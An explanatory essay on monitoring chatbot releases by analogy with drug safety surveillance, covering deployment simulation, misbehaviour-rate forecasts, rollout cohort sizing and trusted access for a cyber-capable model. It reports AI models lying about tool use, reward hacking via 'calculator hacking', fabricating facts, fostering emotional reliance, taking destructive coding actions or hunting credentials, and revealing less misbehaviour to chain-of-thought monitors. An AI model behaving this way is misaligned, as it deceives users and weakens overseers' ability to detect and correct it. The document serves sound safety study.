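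The FDA has relaxed its restrictions on the schizophrenia drug clozapine. It approved the drug in 1989 despite the risk of severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Under a programme that The Medical Letter (2025) dates to 2015, American patients could get clozapine only if they, their prescriber and their pharmacy had enrolled. The prescriber also had to report the results of regular blood tests. The FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025) says that on 24 February 2025 the agency stopped expecting people to take part. It formally removed the programme on 13 June.

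The risk from clozapine is highest in the first 18 weeks and never reaches zero, so the FDA (2025) kept the boxed warning and still recommends the tests. But its review of 20 years of data, including studies through Sentinel, found that prescribers now appear to understand the risk better than they did in 1989. Patients and caregivers also told the agency that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. This is a serious problem because clozapine is more effective than other antipsychotics at reducing the risk of suicide, according to The Medical Letter.

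The lesson for chatbot developers is that safety restrictions need monitoring too. A rule that ends every conversation about self-harm might prevent some bad replies but also cut off people who would have accepted a suggestion to call a helpline. A developer should measure both effects and set a date for reviewing the rule.

### How far the analogy holds

The duty to report is much weaker for chatbots. A few laws require reports of the most serious AI incidents, but nobody has to report most harms to users. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, notes that coverage is very uneven as a result, and that most people have never heard of the databases that accept reports. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* had to gather its cases from the press. Journalists tend to choose dramatic stories, so a PRR calculated from such cases would largely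 measure how much publicity each kind of harm received.

In one respect, though, the developer of a hosted chatbot has better data than a drug regulator. It knows how many conversations it has hosted and which version produced each reply, so it can calculate true rates and compare them between versions. This makes its records more like Sentinel's than the Yellow Card scheme's. But chat logs cover only the conversation, so they usually don't show that someone later went to hospital, as a health record may. For a model with openly published weights, outside reports may be the only evidence the developer gets.

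Chatbot monitoring also lacks independence, because the developer typically collects the evidence, decides what counts as harm and earns money from the product. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with American banking, where regulators review hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. They find no comparable oversight of frontier AI developers, who have reasons to withhold information.

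Drug monitoring also depends on the product staying the same. Clozapine is the same molecule it was in 1989, so the FDA could combine evidence from two decades. But a complaint about Claude Code from the first days of April 2026 could have concerned the lower reasoning setting, the bug that deleted old reasoning, or both. Reports about chatbots therefore need to record the version, much as a drug report records the batch number. Balendran and colleagues ask for this in reports on medical AI, along with details of the other software involved.

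Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls* that AI systems modify themselves by learning from new data, so the product in use may drift away from the approved version. Hosted chatbots change mostly when the developer releases an update, because a model's weights do not normally change while people talk to it. The developer can give a version number to each change in the weights, the system prompt or the filters. Memory is harder to handle because it differs from user to user.

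The dose is harder to define. A patient might take 50 milligrams of a drug a day, but an hour with a chatbot could be spent on a spreadsheet or on suicidal thoughts. Bernstein suggests that companies might have to report how many hours people spend with companion bots, chatbots designed to simulate a human relationship. That would help, but hours alone are hard to interpret. Bernstein cites research that links heavy, long-term use to greater loneliness, but lonely people may well choose to talk to a chatbot for longer. To study dose properly, a developer would also need to know what people talked about and how they were doing before they started.

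Because chatbots reach many users quickly, they can reveal rare, fast harms much sooner than drugs can. If a harm affects one person in 100,000, a trial of 1,000 patients will almost certainly miss it, but about 50 people would suffer it in a 1% cohort of ChatGPT's weekly users in spring 2025. But if a problem takes four years to emerge, as the first safety event typically did in Downing's study, the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

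Covid vaccination is a better precedent for a release as fast as the GPT-4o update. *Artificial intelligence in vaccine development* credits near-real-time monitoring with helping to identify two rare harms quickly: blood clots after some vaccines and heart inflammation after others. Health authorities watched the data while millions of people were being vaccinated. A chatbot developer that widens a release within days would need to watch for serious harms just as closely.

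Causation is in some ways easier to establish for chatbots than for drugs. To find out why a chatbot gave a dangerous reply, engineers can run the same conversation many times through the old and new versions. They can also remove one component at a time, a method called ablation that Balendran and colleagues recommend for medical AI. This is like stopping and restarting a drug, but without putting a patient at risk.

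Showing that the reply harmed the person is much harder. Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*, a review of drug monitoring, that the side effects of psychiatric drugs are often subjective, delayed and difficult to separate from the illness. The same is true of a chatbot's effects on someone who was already in distress. A randomised comparison could separate those effects from the existing distress, as the placebo trial did for Vioxx. Developers already run A/B tests, but for this purpose they would have to follow users for months, ask about their wellbeing and get their consent.

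### Proposals to monitor AI like drugs

Researchers proposed drug-style monitoring for medical AI before ChatGPT existed. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) called for surveillance after launch, with repeat tests at fixed intervals. For a system that keeps changing and that nobody can monitor, the paper suggests a short licence that lapses unless the system passes its tests again. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* proposes that developers write the monitoring plan before deployment, including alert thresholds, the people responsible and the conditions for a rollback. This makes sense for chatbots too, because a company that sets its thresholds after a popular launch will be tempted to set them high.

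Balendran and colleagues also want each medical AI system to come with a list of its known harms, arranged by seriousness and frequency as on a drug leaflet. Leaflets use standard terms for frequency, such as "rare" for a side effect that affects between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 patients. Chatbot developers could publish misbehaviour rates in the same way, as long as they stated whether they counted replies, conversations or users.

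Other proposals would create a reporting system for AI in general. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists what the designers of such a system would have to settle: which events to report, what a report should contain, who must or may report, and who receives the information. Gailmard and colleagues add deadlines, penalties and legal protection for those who report to this list. They would begin by requiring reports of only a few narrowly defined, severe events and making other reports voluntary, because broad rules could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. But a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy, which did mild harm to many people and perhaps grave harm to a few, might never meet the definition of a severe event.

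Bernstein goes further and proposes pre-launch approval, compulsory reporting and recall powers for companion bots. Most recalls of drugs and cars are voluntary, but Bernstein argues that companies cooperate because a regulator could force them to. Recalling a chatbot should also be easier than recalling a physical product. Carmakers already correct some defects by remote software update, and a bot's developer could disable a harmful feature the same way, without any action by the user.

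Bernstein answers objections that monitoring would burden companies and that good data are hard to get by arguing that companies already collect the data for advertising and training. This is convincing for hours of use but less so for illness or isolation, which happen outside the conversation. A recall can also do harm. Bernstein notes that people in intimate relationships with companion bots were very distressed when updates changed the bots' personalities. Doctors often reduce a drug's dose gradually because stopping suddenly can also harm patients, but a developer could hardly leave a dangerous feature running while users got used to losing it.

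Approval before launch is the most disputed part. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) explored FDA-style oversight for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which chatbots and other products run. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that the FDA's approach suits particular applications better, because testers can check whether a product is safe and effective for a given use, whereas for a general model they would have to identify the possible harms in advance. Carpenter and Ezell similarly argue that drug testers know to look for liver damage and have established ways to measure it, while some harms from AI may be ones nobody has imagined. General chatbots don't fit neatly into either category, since they are finished products with almost unlimited uses.

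The American government considered FDA-style approval for AI models in 2026. In May, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, spoke of releasing models once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order that followed set up voluntary evaluation and explicitly ruled out reading it as a licensing regime (Cato Institute, 2026). In July, the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). The idea still has prominent supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI and who called for an FDA-style approval system in October (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

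Opponents also object on constitutional grounds. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that chatbots produce speech, so requiring government approval before release could be unlawful censorship. It prefers voluntary testing and shared information about threats. The constitutional objection is much weaker against monitoring after release, because a developer that must report serious harms can still launch its chatbot without permission.

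## Can a release be rehearsed on past conversations?

A chatbot developer can rehearse a release by having the unreleased model answer past conversations from its records. This shows roughly how the model would have behaved with those users, and if it misbehaves, no user sees the reply.

### Shadow testing

The simplest kind of rehearsal, shadow testing, uses live traffic. When a user sends a message, the service sends it to both the current model and the new one. The user sees only the current model's reply, and the service stores the new model's for engineers to examine. In a canary release, by contrast, some users see the new model's replies.

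For a web service, shadow testing shows whether new software crashes or slows down under real load. For a chatbot, it also shows how the new model would answer what people are asking that day. But the developer pays for two replies to every copied message, and the test can't show how a conversation with the new model would develop, because the user's next message responds to the old model. Engineers also have to stop the new model from taking actions, because if both models could use someone's email account, one request might send two emails.

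### Deployment simulation in five steps

Deployment simulation, the OpenAI method mentioned earlier, works from stored conversations. A developer can therefore run it without touching the live service and repeat it for each candidate model. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
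2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any discoveries to the list of known misbehaviours, settle how to measure each one, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast, which can inform the decision to release.
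5. After the release, apply the same measurements to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

If the model lies about using a tool in 20 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast rate after release is also 20 per 100,000. A set of deliberately difficult prompts does not give such a forecast. The simulation also gives the model few signs that it is being tested. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

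### The trial on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the rest were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies.

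The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses in advance:

- Simulation would forecast misbehaviour rates better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.
- It would also do better than Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult real prompts.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

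The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any member looked at the outcomes. OpenAI did not have these final forecasts when it decided to launch. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform either alternative.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

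Simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). When smaller changes are included, simulation was right on 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts on 16. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release.

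Forecasts of the rates themselves were rougher. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but it was high partly because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others. A forecast can rank them correctly while missing every change in their rates.

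The first hypothesis failed. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
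| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But its predictions for fabricated facts and calculator hacking were less accurate than assuming the rates would stay the same.

To compare the methods, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual outcome. If the forecast rate is p, and K of N real replies misbehave, the score is:

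−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Simulation had the better (lower) score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than that of the no-change assumption. Its gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference. Common behaviours dominate this average. The forecast for extremist content was too low by a factor of more than three but barely affected the average because such content is rare.

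In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the new rate with a smaller error than assuming no change did. It did so in only 3 of the 9 categories whose rates changed less. A developer can't know beforehand which categories will change, so it has reason to look at both predictions and investigate where they disagree.

The evidence for the second hypothesis was positive but weak. Simulation did better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047 (the chance of a result at least this good if Simulation had no real advantage). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

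The third hypothesis held, since an audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The 0.003% threshold assumes that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 0.003% would occur about 20 times in the sample on average, and fewer than ten times in only one of 200 such samples. If the audit is less sensitive than the researchers assumed, it could have missed behaviours more common than 0.003%.

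### Calculator hacking

The method's main success in finding a new fault involved the same behaviour as its largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 began to use its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. For example, it might enter a multiplication into the tool and present the answer as something it had looked up. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

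Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This was the only new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so the finding rests on a single case. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was also relatively easy to find because it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

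For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference between these replies and the real ones had to come from the simulation's technical set-up. The researchers then measured the effect of the change in conversations by comparing these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations.

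The set-up caused most of the largest errors. Without that source of error, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their software generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it. A developer can run a similar check before a launch by having the current model answer its own recent conversations. If the simulation can't reproduce the current model's known rates, there is little reason to trust its forecasts for the next model.

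### What a rehearsal leaves out

The simulation stops after the candidate model writes one reply, so the user cannot object, ask a follow-up question or act on bad advice. The old model wrote any earlier replies, so the simulation cannot show whether the new model would lead someone astray over a long conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That result is plausible for a lie about a tool, which takes only one reply, but it is less reassuring for emotional reliance, which can build up over many. The forecast rate of emotional reliance was only a third of the real rate, though the single-reply format may not be the reason.

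OpenAI tests longer conversations separately. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users pressed the model on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and OpenAI checked every reply. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the test cannot show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

The sample was also limited to people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not keep in a user's history. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions. Old conversations don't cover new features either, because they contain no requests for a tool that did not yet exist.

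Rehearsals also cannot reliably measure rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's scale, such a failure could still occur thousands of times a week. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the resulting bias, but this does not help with failures that only a new feature can trigger.

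Every rate depends on an automatic grader. The same grader produces the forecast and the later check, so if it overlooks a fault in both, the forecast will still look accurate. To detect deception, the graders also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If future models reveal less in their chain of thought, their measured rates of deception may fall even if their behaviour stays the same.

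### A public version for outside auditors

Outside auditors do not have access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gathered them by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

When Williams and colleagues ran the simulation on 100,000 of these WildChat conversations, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate of a misbehaviour, a useful result for data two to three years old, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat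 at a rate similar to that in real use, although the old conversations contained no calculator hacking.

WildChat is much weaker on behaviour tied to tools and long tasks. Errors in the six categories most relevant to this behaviour were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

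Auditors also lack access to the model's chain of thought. In a test by Williams and colleagues, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors grew most for estimates of concealed uncertainty, becoming about three times larger, presumably because a confident answer does not show whether the model had doubts.

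A shared set of conversations also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. OpenAI's o3 gave nearly the same order as a second judge, but it could share that bias.

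Developers who openly publish a model's weights cannot see most of its use. A public collection of conversations like WildChat may therefore be their best material for a rehearsal, but nobody can fully check the forecast after release.

### Rehearsing work with tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and changing files. Those files have changed by the time the task is rehearsed. Running an unreleased model on live systems doesn't solve this, because the model might cause the damage that the rehearsal is meant to predict.

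Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

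Developers can also replay old tasks to test a fix. After OpenAI paused the long-running model described earlier, it recreated a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But a model does not always repeat its misbehavior, so a replay may go well by chance even if the fix doesn't work.

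### Forecasts in later launches

OpenAI now includes simulation results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI was more confident. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of a family of three models, it forecast 40% more forbidden sexual content than for GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and about 40% fewer forbidden replies on mental health. The simulation showed no calculator hacking. OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories it tested, and its threshold meant that up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed.

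The July card did not compare the forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what had happened, because OpenAI had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future. Without that fifth step, a forecast is only another test before release. A developer can avoid this problem by using the old measuring procedure once on the released model before replacing it.

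The card gives one rough comparison between simulation and real use. Simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions in coding work more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring inside OpenAI showed increases of a similar size. However, some of the simulated tasks came from staff use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was only partly based on an older model's traffic.

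Before launching GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI ran 54,218 internal coding tasks through both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automatic monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). However, Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys.

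Astra also showed more signs of suspecting a test. Its reasoning mentioned one in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this check misses any suspicion that the model does not write down, and the same card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. The monitor that produced the flags relies on that reasoning, so some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch, lists the lower number of flags and the weaker monitoring as separate points. This concern is greater for deception than for destructive actions, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can often recognise without reading the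 reasoning.

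## How large should the first group of users be, and who should be in it?

Testing a new version on old conversations puts no users at risk, but it can't show how people will respond to that version, so the developer eventually has to let some people use it. How many users the developer needs depends mostly on how rare the failure it is looking for is, and on whether it wants to see that failure once or measure a change in how often it happens.

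### Seeing a rare failure once

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of conversations. The chance that one conversation avoids it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent conversations all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that it never occurs in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% sure that it occurs at least once, a developer needs enough conversations to bring that chance down to 5%. When p is small, this takes about n = 3/p conversations, which statisticians call the rule of three. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 looked for new misbehaviour with a rate of about 0.003% or more. At 0.003%, a developer needs about 3/0.00003 = 100,000 conversations.

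By the same rule, if 100,000 conversations contain no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 100,000. That may not be reassuring for a large service. With 500 million conversations a week, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 15,000 weekly failures.

This assumes that somebody notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study found no harm, readers check how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they included and for how long. If a chatbot developer's automatic grader recognises only half of the failures, the developer needs 200,000 conversations instead of 100,000. A single failure can also look like a fluke, which is one reason to collect more conversations than the minimum. According to the plan for *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection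 for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, a drug study, about 3,800 patients would be enough to see one case of a reaction with a rate of 0.079%. The researchers chose to enrol 20,000, partly because they also wanted a more precise rate and evidence about who was most at risk.

### Detecting a change in the rate

Most known misbehaviours already occur at some low rate, so one more case means little. The developer wants to know whether the new version misbehaves more often than the old one. Suppose the old version fails in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 20 in the new version. The developer runs an A/B test, which gives each version to a separate group of users, called an arm.

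The developer must also decide how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of conversations needed in each arm is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate (0.0001) and p₂ is the new one (0.0002). The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the developer hopes to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the rate hasn't changed, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The formula gives about 235,000 conversations in each arm.

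The developer needs this many conversations because failures are so rare that chance could hide a doubling in a smaller sample. In 235,000 conversations per arm, the old version would be expected to fail about 23 or 24 times and the new one about 47 times. The difference between these counts has a standard deviation, or typical chance variation, of about 8.4. The expected difference is 2.8 times that, which matches the 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula. With only 100,000 conversations per arm, the developer would expect 10 failures from the old version and 20 from the new one, and would miss the doubling more than half the time.

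The formula treats every conversation as independent, but one person's conversations tend to be similar. Someone who asks about their medication tonight may well ask again tomorrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, addresses a similar problem in testing, where treating repeated samples as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

Trials that randomise whole classrooms or hospitals correct for this by multiplying the sample by a "design effect". *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the formula:

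Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In a chatbot trial, m is the number of conversations per user, and the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how alike one user's conversations are. If m is 10 and the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The developer then needs about 447,000 conversations in each arm, from about 44,700 users.

For a failure this rare, a correlation of 0.1 means that if one of a user's conversations goes wrong, each of the others has about a 10% chance of going wrong too. The true correlation could be higher or lower, and the developer would have to estimate it from its own records. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* also advises care with the design effect when outcomes are rare and suggests checking the power by simulation, so the 447,000 is only a rough guide.

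Smaller changes and rarer failures need far more data:

| Failures per 100,000 conversations (old and new version) | Conversations per arm if all are independent | Conversations per arm with ten per user and a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 235,000 | 447,000 |
| 10 and 15 | 785,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10 and 12 | 4.3 million | 8.2 million |
| 1 and 2 | 2.4 million | 4.5 million |

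A developer could avoid the penalty for clustering by examining only one conversation per user. But it would then have to expose 235,000 people to the risk of the new version instead of 44,700.

A developer should therefore work out how many users the cohort needs and then convert that number into a percentage, rather than start from a figure such as "1% of users". The 44,700 users in the new version's arm are less than 0.01% of the people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, but about 4.5% of the users of a service with a million. About 89 conversations in that arm would fail by the time the developer found the fault, 45 more than with the old version. Releasing the same fault to 500 million people who each have one conversation a week would cause 50,000 extra failures in the first week.

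The calculation is for one behaviour, tested once, at the end. Testing every day raises the chance of a false alarm, and so does tracking many behaviours. A developer that tests 20 behaviours at the 5% level will get one false alarm on average, even if nothing has changed.

### What more users cannot show

If 70,000 people use a new version for one day, they may have as many conversations as 10,000 people would in a week. But nobody in the larger group has used it for more than a day, so the developer learns nothing about harms that take longer to appear. For example, someone who gradually stops seeing friends because they prefer the chatbot will at first look like any other satisfied user.

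Detecting slow harms from a chatbot, as from a drug, requires a comparison group as well as time. If everyone moves to the new version after a week, nobody is left to compare with. But users kept on the old version miss any improvements, and the developer has to run two versions.

Even a large cohort can also miss harms to groups it includes few or no members of. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety researchers apply the rule of three separately to groups such as men and women or different ages. Suppose 2,000 of a cohort's 100,000 conversations are with people over 70, and none goes wrong. The developer can conclude only that the failure rate for this group is below 150 per 100,000, a limit 50 times higher than for the whole cohort. If the cohort includes nobody over 70, adding more users in the same way will never reveal the problems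 this group would have.

### Choosing the cohort

The obvious candidates for a first cohort differ in what they reveal and in who bears the risk:

| Cohort | What it reveals | Whom it exposes | How it biases the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Faults in demanding work, with detailed reports | Employees, and the company's own systems if the model can act on them | Staff know how the model is supposed to behave and often share technical interests |
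| Opt-in testers | Unplanned uses and opinions about tone | People who agreed to take part | Enthusiasts may overlook faults or go looking for them |
| Random users | How often failures occur in ordinary use | Anyone, usually without their knowledge | Little bias, but small groups supply few conversations |
| Paying tiers | Problems in heavy use and long tasks | Customers who may rely on the chatbot for work | Leaves out people who can't or won't pay |
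| Countries | Problems with a language or local law | One population, which bears all the early faults | National differences can look like differences between versions |
| Vetted organisations | The uses and dangers of specialised abilities | The organisations and those who depend on their systems | Says little about personal conversations or misuse by strangers |

Only a random sample of users gives a fair estimate of how often the general public will encounter a failure. Other groups, such as staff and volunteers, are better for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. This supports the usual order, in which staff and volunteers find the most obvious faults before the chatbot reaches a random sample of users.

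A company's own staff can be too large a first group. Before Anthropic gave its employees wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, for the first time, to gain assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's internal systems.

A company that launches in one country first can translate the product, brief local support staff and keep the launch small. But if it compares that country with another, it can't easily separate the effect of the model from those of language, culture and local events. Randomly assigning users within the country solves this problem, but it doesn't address the complaint that people in small or poor countries should not have to test products for everyone else.

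### Minors and people in crisis

A faulty chatbot could especially harm children and people in crisis. A developer has good reason to leave them out of the first group, but then it learns nothing about how the new version responds to them. Drug trials that exclude very young children have the same problem.

The developer could keep accounts it knows belong to under-18s on the old version until the adult stages are over, then hold a separate, smaller stage for them, with parental consent and its own gate. Before that stage, it could run simulated conversations with young users and ask specialists in child development to read the replies. Some minors will have given a false age and will get the new version with the adults, so protections for young people need to work from the first day of the rollout.

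People in crisis are harder to leave out, because someone may join a cohort while working on a spreadsheet and write about suicide a week later. The developer could move such a conversation to the old version, but this helps only if the old version handles crises better, and a sudden change of tone could upset the user. Moving these conversations also makes the new version look safer than it is, because its results leave out the hardest cases. Analysts should publish the number of conversations moved with the results.

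The new version will eventually have to talk to people in crisis, because the old one will be retired. The developer can start by sending it a small share of these conversations and having trained staff read them within hours. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a crisis and the new version handles 1% of those badly. The developer would need a random sample of about 300,000 conversations to be 95% sure of including at least one such failure. If it could identify the crisis conversations and sample only from those, it would need about 300. Because these conversations are very private, the developer should limit who can read them and tell users that staff may do so.

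### Trusted access and Claude Mythos Preview

A random cohort is a bad choice for some abilities. If a model can break into computer systems, a random 1% of users will include some who want to use it for that. In these cases a developer can use trusted access, which means releasing a model or capability only to vetted people or organisations.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed that developers manage access to their models to give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers. Developers would promote wide use of lower-risk abilities, even by publishing the model. They would restrict access to riskier ones, at the extreme to themselves and governments. A developer can let vetted organisations try a model before publishing its weights, but it can't control who has access afterwards.

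Anthropic used trusted access for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. In tests, the model could, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers did not know about. It found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic chose trusted access to give defenders a head start. It said its safety policy for models did not require this, so the decision was a judgement about this model rather than the result of a condition set in advance.

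The programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 outside launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It said it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it released any model of this class, and it planned to try them first on a less capable model.

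On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group covered industries that had been scarce in the first, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

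The cohort suited its purpose, but Anthropic could learn little from it about a public release. Vetted defenders don't behave like criminals, so their use couldn't show how well safeguards would hold up against people trying to get around them. They also didn't resemble ordinary users. In its safety report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called tests of user wellbeing and political bias "less relevant" because so few people would have the model, though it ran them anyway.

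### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

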